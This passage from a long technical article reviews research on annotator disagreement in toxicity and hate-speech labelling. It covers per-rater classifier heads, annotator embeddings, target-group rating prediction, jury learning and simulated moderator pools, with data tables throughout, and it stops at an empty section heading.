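Gordon and colleagues' best-known result concerns Jigsaw's toxicity data and uses AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Published models had an AUC of 0.95 when tested on majority labels. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly had an AUC of 0.73 when tested against the raters' estimated primary labels.

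The 0.73 figure belongs to a hypothetical classifier that reproduces every majority decision, and it shows how much people would still disagree with such a system. The drop from 0.95 therefore doesn't measure how much worse any real classifier became. A classifier with graded scores could do somewhat better on AUC by ranking comments that 90% of people find toxic above those that 60% do. But the same disagreement remains once it has to remove a comment or leave it up. On a comment with a true 60–40 split, either decision goes against at least 40% of people.

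## Predicting each rater's judgement

A classifier trained on label distributions can learn that a fifth of raters will object to a comment, but not which ones. A per-rater model can learn that the same few people object whenever a coded insult appears, a pattern that random misclicks would not produce. The model needs a dataset with rater IDs and enough labels from each person to learn this.

### One output per rater

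The most widely copied design comes from Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*. A shared text encoder, the language model BERT, turns each post x into a vector h of 768 numbers. Each rater j has a small output layer of their own, called a head, which turns h into a probability. With two labels, this amounts to

p_j(hateful | x) = σ(w_j · h + b_j)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and the weights w_j and the offset b_j belong to rater j alone. The loss covers only the labels that exist:

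L = −Σ log p_j(y_ij | x_i), summed over every post i and every rater j who labelled it

Training on a label y_ij updates the shared encoder and the head for the rater who gave that label. So a head trained on 500 posts still benefits from an encoder trained on the whole dataset.

Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 raters. They compared it with a classifier trained on majority labels, with 18 separate models (one for each rater), and with a simpler version in which one layer produces all 18 outputs. For the three approaches that predict each rater's label, they predicted the majority label by a vote among all 18 outputs.

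| Model | F1, majority label | F1, raters' own labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not tested | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| One head per rater | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The separate models did worst on the majority label, probably because each was trained only on the posts that one rater had labelled. Heads on a shared encoder avoided this problem and added less than two minutes to the training time.

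The variance of the heads' predictions also measures uncertainty. If a share q of the heads predict "hateful", the variance is q(1 − q), which runs from 0 to 0.25. The variance averaged 0.049 when the combined prediction matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. It also tracked the raters' disagreement better than a single classifier's confidence did. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high variance to human moderators.

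### Raters who labelled few items

With two outputs, a head has 2 × (768 + 1) = 1,538 numbers to learn from one person's labels. In GoEmotions, the dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 raters had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. The emotions were also rare. Raters marked fear on 1.6% of comments on average, so a rater with 100 labels has about a 20% chance of never having marked it. That rater's head then has no examples of fear to learn from and will probably predict "no" for every comment.

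With all 82 raters, the per-rater model predicted the majority label better than the ordinary classifier for two of six emotions. After Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 raters with the fewest labels, it did better for four of the six, though the two models' scores still largely overlapped. This cutoff removed more than a third of the raters, regardless of their views. If a project recruits a few minority-group raters late, or gives them only comments about their own group, the same rule could exclude them.

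Grouping raters is another way to get enough labels for each output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree and trains one output per cluster. It reports better results than both majority-label training and individual rater models, with less training compute than the individual models. Clustering can preserve a dissenting view that the rest of the cluster shares, but a rater who agrees with nobody on coded insults is still put in a cluster, where the other members can outvote them.

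### A vector for each rater

The second design replaces the heads with a short vector e_j for each rater and one function φ that all raters share:

p(hateful | x, j) = σ(φ(h, e_j))

*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) learns these vectors together with the classifier. In *AnnoBERT*, Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) calculate them from each rater's labelling history, using a method from recommender systems that estimates a person's sensitivity to different topics. Their vectors have only ten numbers, so there is far less to learn about each person than with a head. φ learns from everybody's labels. Xu and Jurgens consider this design better suited to pools of thousands of raters with few labels each.

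What the vector can express depends on φ. Suppose φ simply adds a score for the text to a score for the rater:

φ(h, e_j) = u · h + v · e_j

The second term is the same for every post, so it can represent a rater who is stricter or more lenient about everything, but not one who objects only to coded insults. For that, the rater's vector has to change how the model processes the text. AnnoBERT does this by passing the text and rater vectors together through six more layers of the network. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) also found that text and rater information worked best in combination.

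Sharing φ lets the model fill gaps in one rater's record from similar raters. This helps it predict general strictness but can cause errors when a rater knows something few others do. Suppose coded insults make up 5% of comments, and a rater who recognises them has labelled 20 comments. There is a 36% chance that she saw no coded insults and only a 26% chance that she saw more than one. She agrees with everyone on the other comments, so her vector will resemble the majority's, and the model will predict that she misses coded insults as most raters do.

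### What averaging does to minority predictions

A platform usually needs one decision per comment, so developers combine the predictions for individual raters by taking a vote or an average. If a model correctly predicts all ten raters in the pool where three recognise a coded insult, "toxic" loses the vote seven to three and has an average probability of only about 0.3. The comment stays up under either method, even though the model has learned the minority judgement.

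Averaging can also lower the test score of a perfect model. If three of the ten raters, chosen at random, label each comment, 18.3% of the coded insults get at least two of the dissenters and therefore the majority label "toxic". The model's combined output for all ten raters is still "not toxic", so the test counts each of those comments as an error.

A developer can also combine the individual outputs in other ways. In jury learning, for example, the developer chooses whose predicted votes count. Most studies that compare per-rater training with simpler methods combine the outputs by voting or averaging, so their results depend on that choice as well as on what the models learned.

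### Three ways of training on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on HateXplain, which has three raters per post. In the test data, raters disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that the majority labelled offensive, 50.5% of those it labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those it labelled normal.

Raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The researchers compared pairs of raters' highlights on boundary posts, the large group that split raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". They measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number that at least one highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 and 58.2% had more than 0.5. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that wasn't significant.

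This overlap in highlighted words is good evidence against careless clicking as the main cause of disagreement, since people who hadn't read the post would be unlikely to pick the same words. It doesn't rule out other mistakes. Two raters can both highlight a slur while one misunderstands the definition of hate speech. In a short post with one obvious slur, the overlap will be high whatever the reason for their disagreement.

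The team then trained one BERT classifier on majority labels, one on label distributions and one with a separate head for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The per-rater model averaged the probabilities from all its heads.

| | Majority labels | Label distributions | Per-rater heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
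| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Contested posts where the prediction matched an outvoted label | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method recovers accuracy on contested posts and that projects should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But they scored accuracy against the majority label, so a model that represented outvoted raters would also score lower on contested posts.

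The fifth row gives a partial check on this explanation. Compared with majority-label training, the per-rater model matched the majority on 3.4 percentage points fewer contested posts. It matched an outvoted label on 1.6 points more, so predictions that matched none of the post's three raters rose by 1.8 points. Training on label distributions increased matches with outvoted labels by almost as much, while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points.

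The study doesn't compare each head's predictions with its own rater's labels, which would show whether the heads had learned individual standards. Some probably had too little data, since a head with three outputs has 2,307 parameters and the minimum was 50 posts per rater. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging may hide dissent that individual heads have learned. The per-rater model's lower confidence on its errors is useful if the platform sends uncertain posts to moderators, but the benefit is small if it removes whatever has the highest score.

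### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

A dataset with few raters and many labels from each avoids training each rater's head on too few labels. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, using written guidelines with examples. They disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

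These raters were unusually reliable. They labelled between 95.3% and 100% of the hidden test items correctly and agreed with their own earlier labels on 93.4% of repeated comments. Yet one Moroccan rater called 33.2% of comments sexist and another 55.3%. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, and the raters may have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. The test items were clear cases, so they can't show who applied the guidelines correctly to borderline comments.

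Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models in three ways: on majority labels, on label distributions, and with one head per rater. When they trained a separate model for each dialect, macro F1 against the majority label averaged 0.751 for the first two methods and 0.755 for per-rater heads. They also measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes on a scale from 0 to 2. It averaged 0.508 for majority labels, 0.486 for label distributions and 0.470 for per-rater heads. However, only five of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a clear change in distance, and one of those was an increase.

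Training on label distributions brought predictions closer to the raters' judgements on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six, a trade-off not visible in the averages. A model can produce this pattern by predicting less extreme shares for all comments, without learning which ones divide people. Per-rater training had smaller effects that varied with the dialect and the training set. For instance, it moved predictions further from the raters' judgements on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments when each dialect had its own model.

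Per-rater models also did poorly at identifying contested comments. Their heads disagreed on roughly the right share of comments (21% to 33%), but often on the wrong ones. Marking every comment as contested would have scored higher on the study's F1 measure for each test set. Lack of data per rater can't fully explain this, since each head learned from about 1,500 comments. The shared encoder may not represent whatever made one rater object.

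The study also showed OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra eight of a rater's labels and asked it to judge as that rater would. Compared with a simple yes-or-no prompt, this lowered the error rate, measured against individual labels, for Saudi and Egyptian comments but raised it from 20.6% to 23.7% for Moroccan ones. Eight examples give little information about how a rater would judge borderline comments on an uncommon topic.

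Some apparent model errors matched an outvoted rater's judgement. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but that most raters had labelled "not sexist". One of the three raters had called 14 of them sexist.

### Twitter's comparison

Per-rater models brought no clear gain in predicting the majority label even at Twitter, which had far more data than these studies. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) used about 380,000 tweets with 1.9 million labels to train classifiers for "marginally abusive" content, which Twitter might avoid recommending rather than remove. They compared majority-label training with Davani and colleagues' two shared-encoder designs and with three methods that estimate each rater's accuracy, including Dawid–Skene.

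The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. It was 0.685 for majority labels, 0.686 for Dawid–Skene, 0.682 for the model with one output layer for all raters and 0.676 for the model with separate heads. The differences weren't significant. Both per-rater models did better than majority-label training until the researchers tuned the training settings, which suggests that the per-rater models were more prone to overfitting, or fitting the data used for tuning too closely.

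Every method performed better with some of the 248 raters excluded than with all of them. Majority-label training, Dawid–Skene and the single-layer per-rater model did best with the 200 raters who had labelled the most. Dropping the other 48 removed nearly a fifth of the raters but almost none of the labels. The researchers recommend setting a minimum number of labels per rater, and they required 2,000 in their main experiments. They didn't report who the excluded raters were.

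Shin and Schoenauer Sebag scored every method against the majority label, so their result is little evidence of whether the per-rater models predicted outvoted judgements well. They left fairness to future work. The result does show that rater-level training isn't an easy way to get better majority predictions when labels are plentiful. They suggest it might help more with less data, since training on 80% of their tweets gave similar results.

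### Predicting the target group's ratings

A developer may care less about each rater's judgement than about what the people a comment targets would think. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that first predicts the target group and then predicts its members' ratings:

1. A language model reads the comment and lists the groups it may harm.
2. The program compares this list with descriptions of the raters and selects those who belong to a listed group.
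3. A second language model reads the comment along with a description of each selected rater and predicts that person's rating, from 0 for "not at all offensive" to 4 for "very offensive".

The descriptions are ordinary sentences about a rater's demographics and answers to a short survey that asked what online content they used, whether they had seen toxic comments or been the target of them, and whether they considered such comments a problem. Each rater had labelled only about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate head, so this design predicts ratings from what the model has learned about similar people.

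The table shows the average error in predicted ratings on the five-point scale.

| Information about the rater | Error, individual ratings | Error, average rating of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Race, social media use and view of toxic posts | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Survey answers alone predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographic questions, so a project could avoid asking about sexual orientation or religion. The model with only three facts about each rater also matched the full demographic model, but one of those facts was race. The program still needs data on who belongs to a target group, which survey answers can only suggest.

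The complete model reduced the average error in predicting individual target group members' ratings from 0.89 to 0.73, and in predicting the group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Fleisig and colleagues propose using the model to flag comments where the target group's predicted rating differs from the majority's, so that a project can collect more labels or ask a moderator. They warn against using it as a substitute for recruiting members of the group.

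The first step, predicting which groups a comment targets, limits what the model can find. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the predicted list was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. This step is likely to fail on a coded insult that doesn't name its target, and the program would then use the wrong raters' judgements or none at all.

Rater descriptions may also help partly by letting the model recognise individuals. More than 91% of the distinct combinations of survey and demographic answers belonged to a single rater. If the training data included the rater's labels for other comments, the model could use the description much like an ID. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues later found that demographic information helped mainly in this way. Adding ID numbers didn't improve Fleisig and colleagues' model, but they suspect that the model makes poor use of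 arbitrary codes. Unique descriptions are also a privacy risk, because anyone who knows a few facts about a rater might be able to find that person's labels.

### Rater groups and target groups together

The current comparison is a model from November 2026. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) use only the rater's racial group a and the target group t. They add a learned vector for each group to the text vector h:

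z = h + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

A head for the rater's group and a head for the target group both read z, and the model adds their scores before converting them to probabilities:

p(toxic | x, a, t) = softmax[g_a(z) + g_t(z)]

A separate head for every pairing of four rater groups and four target groups would require 16 heads, some with very few examples, while this model needs eight. The rater group's head also receives the target group's contribution to z, so the prediction for Asian raters can depend on whether a comment targets Asian or Black people.

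Gupta and colleagues tested the model on a corpus of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, using predictions for raters in the target group. They identified the target group from human labels in one test and with software in another.

| | New model | Rater's group added to the text | Separate head per target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, known targets | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Macro F1, detected targets | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
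| Largest recall gap, known targets | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Largest recall gap, detected targets | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The recall gap is the highest share of toxic posts the model finds for any group minus the lowest. Even when the targets were known, the new model found 70% of toxic posts targeting Black people and 53% of those targeting Asian people.

The second column shows a stand-in for Fleisig and colleagues' 2023 model that uses only a group label, without the survey answers that made the original more accurate. The stand-in also retrained its language model, which has 67 million adjustable numbers, while the new model had about 626,000. The results therefore don't show that the new model would beat the full 2023 model, or that the whole gain comes from how the new model handles groups.

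The best version of the new model trained on every member's own label instead of one combined label per group. With known targets, this raised macro F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65. The model gives all members of a group the same prediction for a comment, so in effect it learns the distribution of labels within each group but not which members dissent. A gay rater who disagrees with most other gay raters would still get the group's prediction.

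The researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because there were too few examples. The model needs less personal information and fewer labels from each rater than Fleisig and colleagues' model, but it still needs enough labels in total from each group.

### When the extra data is worth its cost

A platform that wants only one toxicity score per comment has little reason to build a per-rater model. Davani and colleagues found a modest gain in predicting the majority label on Gab posts, but the Twitter and Arabic studies showed no clear improvement. Training on label distributions, or calibrating with individual labels, captures much of the available information about disagreement without storing a profile of each rater.

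Per-rater models make more sense when the platform will use the separate predictions. For example, it could send a comment to a reviewer from the target group whenever the ratings predicted for raters from that group differ sharply from those predicted for other raters. This requires raters who know the relevant language, such as coded insults, and have labelled enough comments that contain it. A random sample of 1,000 comments would include only about 50 with coded insults if the rate were 5%, and far fewer at the rates usual on a real platform. The project should therefore choose many of the comments for their relevance to the group.

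The labelling need not be expensive. At 15 seconds per comment, the pace in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, 20 raters could label 1,000 comments each in a total of about 83 hours. At the £15 an hour that Bazaid and Zubiaga paid, this would cost £1,250 before recruitment and checks. The work can also distress the raters, since the most informative comments are often insults aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support.

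Privacy risks grow with the amount of data per rater. A thousand labels under one ID can reveal a person's views on religion, sex and politics even if the project never asks about them, and demographic details make it easier to identify the person. A project can limit the risk by collecting only the details that prove useful in its tests and storing them separately from the labels. If group predictions are enough, it can discard the IDs once it has combined the labels by group.

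Before adopting a per-rater model, a project can run a small trial. It should hold back some of each rater's labels and use them to compare the per-rater model with a model trained on label distributions, looking separately at outvoted labels on comments about each target group. Having raters label some comments twice can show which outvoted judgements are stable. If the per-rater model predicts the stable ones no better than the distribution model, the rater profiles add privacy risk without representing the dissenters any better.

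## Choosing whose judgements decide

Even if a per-rater model predicts every vote correctly, the platform has to make one decision about each comment. When four people in ten would remove a comment and six would keep it, either decision applies one group's standard over the other's.

Personal filters may avoid the need to choose whose judgements apply to everyone. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 17,280 American crowd workers rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five raters per comment. All five gave the same rating on only 15% of comments. The researchers fitted a separate threshold for Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, to each person's answers about what they wanted to see. Accuracy was 37% with one shared threshold and averaged 68% with personal ones. This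 comparison overstates the benefit of personal filters, because the shared threshold flagged far too much. The study's figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right about 60% of the time.

Thresholds for whole groups helped much less. Accuracy stayed the same with separate thresholds for LGBTQ+ and other participants, and fell slightly with separate thresholds by race. People in the same group evidently want to see different things.

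Filters also cannot replace removal, because hiding a threat from the person it threatens leaves it visible to everyone else. In 70% of cases where participants didn't want to see a comment, they also wanted it removed for everyone. However, 30% of participants would never have removed any comments.

### Five possible standards

**The general population.** Everyone gets an equal say, and survey researchers know how to estimate what a population thinks from an unrepresentative sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply their method to raters. Each rater in a group gets the weight

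w = group's share of the population / group's share of the rater pool

and the project copies that rater's labels in proportion to the weight. The next table applies the formula to most of Kumar and colleagues' raters, using population shares from the General Social Survey that Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, report. LGB stands for lesbian, gay or bisexual.

| Group | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight |
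|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72.2% | 61.7% | 0.86 |
| Black | 12.9% | 15.1% | 1.17 |
| Hispanic | 2.9% | 13.9% | 4.88 |
| Asian | 5.7% | 3.7% | 0.65 |
| LGB | 16.6% | 6.0% | 0.36 |

Weighting the pool to make it representative would count each Hispanic rater as almost five raters and each LGB rater as about a third of one. Such weighting can therefore reduce a minority's influence. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since one Hispanic rater's misclick would count as nearly five.

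Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with two simulated types of rater, one stricter than the other. Leaving out half of the strict raters made a classifier's probabilities less accurate as estimates of how the population would vote. Copying the remaining strict raters' labels corrected this for offensive language, with little change in F1. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not improve the estimates across all tweets, though it seemed to help on the most contested ones. Weighting is harder with real raters, because it reduces bias only if the project chooses characteristics related to how people label.

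The main objection to this standard is that most people are never the target of a given kind of abuse. A group that makes up 6% of the population can be outvoted on every comment about itself, even if annotators' votes are weighted to match the population perfectly.

**Members of the target group** could decide, because they bear the harm and are more likely to recognise a coded insult. They aren't always stricter than outsiders. Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders rated content about some groups as more toxic than members did. But members have an interest in the outcome. Few people would want police officers to decide which insults to the police stay online, and a religious group could remove criticism of its leaders. Members also disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues object even to comparing white with non-white raters, because this assumes that all people of colour experience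 hate in the same way.

**A community's own users** could judge its posts, since they know the local jokes and have to live with the result. A queer forum can allow a reclaimed slur that a general news site removes. However, a forum's members may not include the people its posts attack, and some forums exist to attack those people. A moderation professional interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) asked whether a platform should listen to a group of users who find child sexual abuse material acceptable.

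**The most cautious rater.** This rule treats a comment as toxic if any rater flags it. It makes sense if missing a threat is much worse than deleting a joke, but a rater who wants a comment removed only has to call it toxic. Kumar and colleagues considered scoring each comment by its highest rating but decided against it because a single outlier often determined the score. At least one rater saw some toxicity in 72% of the comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic". The sample deliberately included many contested comments, so the figure would be lower for ordinary ones.

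In prescriptive labelling, raters only apply a written policy. Their own opinions should matter less, but whoever writes the policy sets the standard. Many of the professionals in *Content Moderation Futures* said that platforms can't be neutral and have to take a stand. For instance, a platform that bans "attacks on any group" has chosen to treat insults to billionaires and to refugees alike.

These standards can be combined. Members of the groups most affected can help write a policy that settles the clear cases and states who judges the rest. The platform then still needs a method for giving those judges the say it has promised them.

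### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide which kinds of people should judge a comment, then uses a per-rater model to predict how they would vote. The system uses Kumar and colleagues' dataset, where raters scored comments from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic").

1. The developer specifies a jury, usually of 12, by describing who should fill each seat. A description can be as simple as "Black" or combine several traits.
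2. The program randomly picks a rater from the dataset who fits each description.
3. The model predicts each juror's rating of the new comment from the text, the juror's earlier ratings and the juror's groups.
4. The program averages the 12 predictions. An average of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more makes the verdict "toxic".
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 100 randomly drawn juries and reports the result of the median jury, along with how many juries reached each verdict.

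The jury can vary with the comment. In one example, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if a tweet mentions #metoo, or to Black raters if it mentions #blm. The program can also search for what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, one changed as little as possible to reverse the verdict.

On 5,000 comments that the model hadn't seen in training, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everybody, was off by 0.90, and a version that knew the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. So most of the gain came from what the model had learned about individuals. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. But most raters had labelled only about 20 comments, too few for the model to learn their rarer judgements.

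### One comment and three juries

Suppose somebody on a forum for LGBTQ+ parents writes, "Keep the church people away from our kids. Their religion is a disease." The model predicts an average rating of 2.0 from devout Christians, 0.5 from LGBTQ+ raters and 0.7 from everyone else. Individual ratings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.2. The platform acts on a verdict if at least 80% of the sampled juries agree, and otherwise sends the comment to a moderator.

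| | General population | Target group | Forum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout Christian jurors | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| LGBTQ+ jurors | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Other jurors | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Average rating | 1.01 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Juries that find it toxic | 51% | 95% | 16% |
| Outcome | moderator decides | removed | stays up |

The text, the model and the raters are the same in every column, so the difference comes entirely from how the developer allocated the jury seats. Changing a few seats can be enough to change the result. If three additional devout Christians replaced two LGBTQ+ jurors and one other on the forum jury, its average would rise to 1.02 and the verdict would become "toxic".

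A policy against attacking people for their religion might settle the case without a jury, but someone would still have to decide whether calling a religion a disease attacks its followers.

The example also assumes that nobody is both devout and LGBTQ+. A gay Christian could fill either kind of seat and might not share the typical view of either group. Separate quotas can miss people who belong to both groups. A jury with four seats for Black raters and four for LGB raters may include straight Black men and white gay men but no Black lesbians. The developer can ask for combined traits, but few raters have several specific traits at once. If traits were unrelated, the 16,221 raters that Chen and Lee analysed would include about 18 Black LGB women aged 55 or over. The jury program refuses a request when it has too few matching raters, which is better than letting two or three people represent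 everyone with those traits.

Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. A devout rater who considers the comment a 2 can raise the jury's average by 0.17 by answering 4, enough to change many close verdicts. Counting yes-or-no votes removes this incentive, since a 2 already counts as toxic. The raters in Kumar and colleagues' survey had no reason to vote strategically because they didn't know that a model would later use their answers to fill juries, but raters recruited for that purpose would know.

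### The moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues showed 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch example comments from an imaginary platform and asked them to compose juries for it. The moderators could choose jurors by gender, race and politics. The study analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used the category "other" to mean "anyone".

Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. Compared with the dataset's raters, who were 74% white, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Their verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments on average. These comments tended to be more contested, with two raters of the same comment disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% where the verdict didn't change.

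Some of the 13.6% of verdicts that changed would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset, because the ordinary classifier was a different and less accurate model. A cleaner test of the effect of choosing a different jury would run both juries through the same model. The figure also doesn't measure whether the new verdicts were better, and there is no neutral way to find out, since the jury is supposed to define what counts as correct.

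### Who may choose the jury

A jury's authority therefore depends on who chose it and how. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they don't claim that their method guarantees fair results. They also warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and then blame the jurors. They want companies to publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders contest it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side excludes a juror for an improper reason.

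Publication alone wouldn't stop a developer from trying juries until one gives the desired verdicts, and the search for counterfactual juries makes this easy. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) notes a similar danger in its method, which asks raters about their experiences of marginalisation before they label. Anything that reliably shifts people's judgements of harm could help a project manufacture the labels it wants. A platform can reduce the risk by settling on the jury and its reasons for choosing it before looking at any verdicts on contested comments.

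Survey evidence suggests the public would be sceptical of a jury chosen by the company. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of different decision-makers on a seven-point scale. Participants had to imagine they disagreed with the decision, since legitimacy matters most to the losing side.

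| Decision-maker | Legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| 30 people from a representative pool, who passed a test and discuss | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Three people from a representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The questions concerned misleading content, and people may feel differently about hate speech. Still, a simulated jury has few of the features that raised the ratings. Its members never see or discuss the comment, an algorithm supplies their votes, and the company decides the jury's makeup. Increasing a lay jury from three people to 30 helped, but increasing it to 3,000 didn't help further. A platform could afford to convene 30 real people for its hardest questions, such as where a policy should draw the line, and then use predicted votes for the millions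 of comments that follow.

### Simulated moderator pools

Chen and Lee reanalysed Kumar and colleagues' survey to find out how the make-up of a moderator pool affects different users. Jury learning uses the same American raters. After exclusions, Chen and Lee had 16,221 respondents and 102,463 comments. Respondents had said whether each comment should be allowed or removed, or whether the decision depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed" as a vote for removal.

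Among people who judged the same comments, women wanted removal more often than men (33% against 30%), and LGB respondents slightly more often than others (33% against 31%). Asian (39%), Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) respondents all wanted removal more often than white respondents. These estimates use only comments that divided the respondents, whereas across all comments, people chose removal about 15% of the time.

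In the simulation, the researchers drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, one of those members decided, using the answer they had given in the survey. The researchers then calculated how much this reduced the toxicity that each group of users perceived:

reduction = (average toxicity before − average toxicity of the remaining comments) / average toxicity before

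They repeated this 2,000 times for each mix. When the share of men rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users got a smaller reduction than other users until about 40% of the pool was LGB. Four other pools matched the American population, Reddit moderators, people with moderation experience and people without it. In each of these, Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups analysed, ranging from 10.6% to 13.5%.

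To study decisions by several moderators, the researchers used a model to predict how respondents would have judged comments they hadn't rated. When three of five moderators had to agree, LGB users reached parity only when LGB moderators made up about 70% of the pool, and Black users reached parity with white users when Black moderators made up about 60%. The table shows the gaps in percentage points across the four pools.

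| Decision rule | LGB minus other users | Black minus white users |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator | −6.4 to −3.9 | −5.4 to −3.8 |
| Majority of five | −6.4 to −4.2 | −5.6 to −4.1 |
| Any of five flags | −15.6 to −7.6 | −12.0 to −6.9 |

The last row is evidence against relying on the most cautious rater to protect minorities. When most raters are straight and white, the most cautious one usually is too. This rule removes more comments overall, so LGB and Black users may still see less toxicity than under the other rules, but other users benefit more than they do.

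Protecting every group equally also conflicts with giving every person an equal say. If a platform fills 40% of its annotator pool from the 6% of Americans who identify as LGB, each of them gets about ten times as much representation as any other American. The platform may have good reasons for doing this, but the pool no longer represents the population.

### What the simulation misses

Some of the missing protection may reflect what members of the group want. In Chen and Lee's regressions, among respondents who rated the same comment "very toxic", the odds of asking for its removal were less than half as high for LGB respondents as for other respondents. For Black respondents, the odds were about two-thirds of those for white respondents. The simulation counts a comment as a failure of protection if LGB users find it toxic and it stays up, even if they would have left it up themselves.

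Small groups also had few raters per comment. More than two-thirds of the comments rated by any LGB respondent had only one LGB rater. When that person was also the simulated moderator, the same individual decided on removal and supplied the whole group's toxicity rating. People tend to remove what they personally find toxic, so moderators would appear to protect their own group even if every group had the same standards. Chen and Lee acknowledge that the survey data link each decision to the same person's perception.

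The estimates can vary considerably with the method, as they did for Hispanic users. In the main simulation, replacing the representative pool with either the Reddit pool or the pool with moderation experience cut their reduction from 26.6% to about 15%. With predicted decisions on all comments, the same changes lowered it by only three or four percentage points. The gaps for LGB and Black users were much more consistent across the two methods.

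The formula does not account for the people whose posts are removed. Suppose a group rates five comments 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4, for an average of 1.6. Removing only the last lowers the average to 1.0, a reduction of 37.5%. Removing the last three lowers it to 0, a reduction of 100%, even though the comment rated 1 may contain nothing worse than swearing. People whose posts are removed may belong to the groups the platform wants to protect. Chen and Lee themselves cite research in which users and algorithms disproportionately flagged posts about experiences of racism. A platform that chose its pool by this measure alone would favour people who remove many comments. It should also count wrongful removals, separately for each group of authors.

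Finally, the respondents gave their own opinions without a policy to follow, and the simulation has no appeals or professional reviewers. The simulation shows that the make-up of a pool can matter, but the 40% figure isn't a recruitment target for a real platform.

### Recruiting minority-group raters

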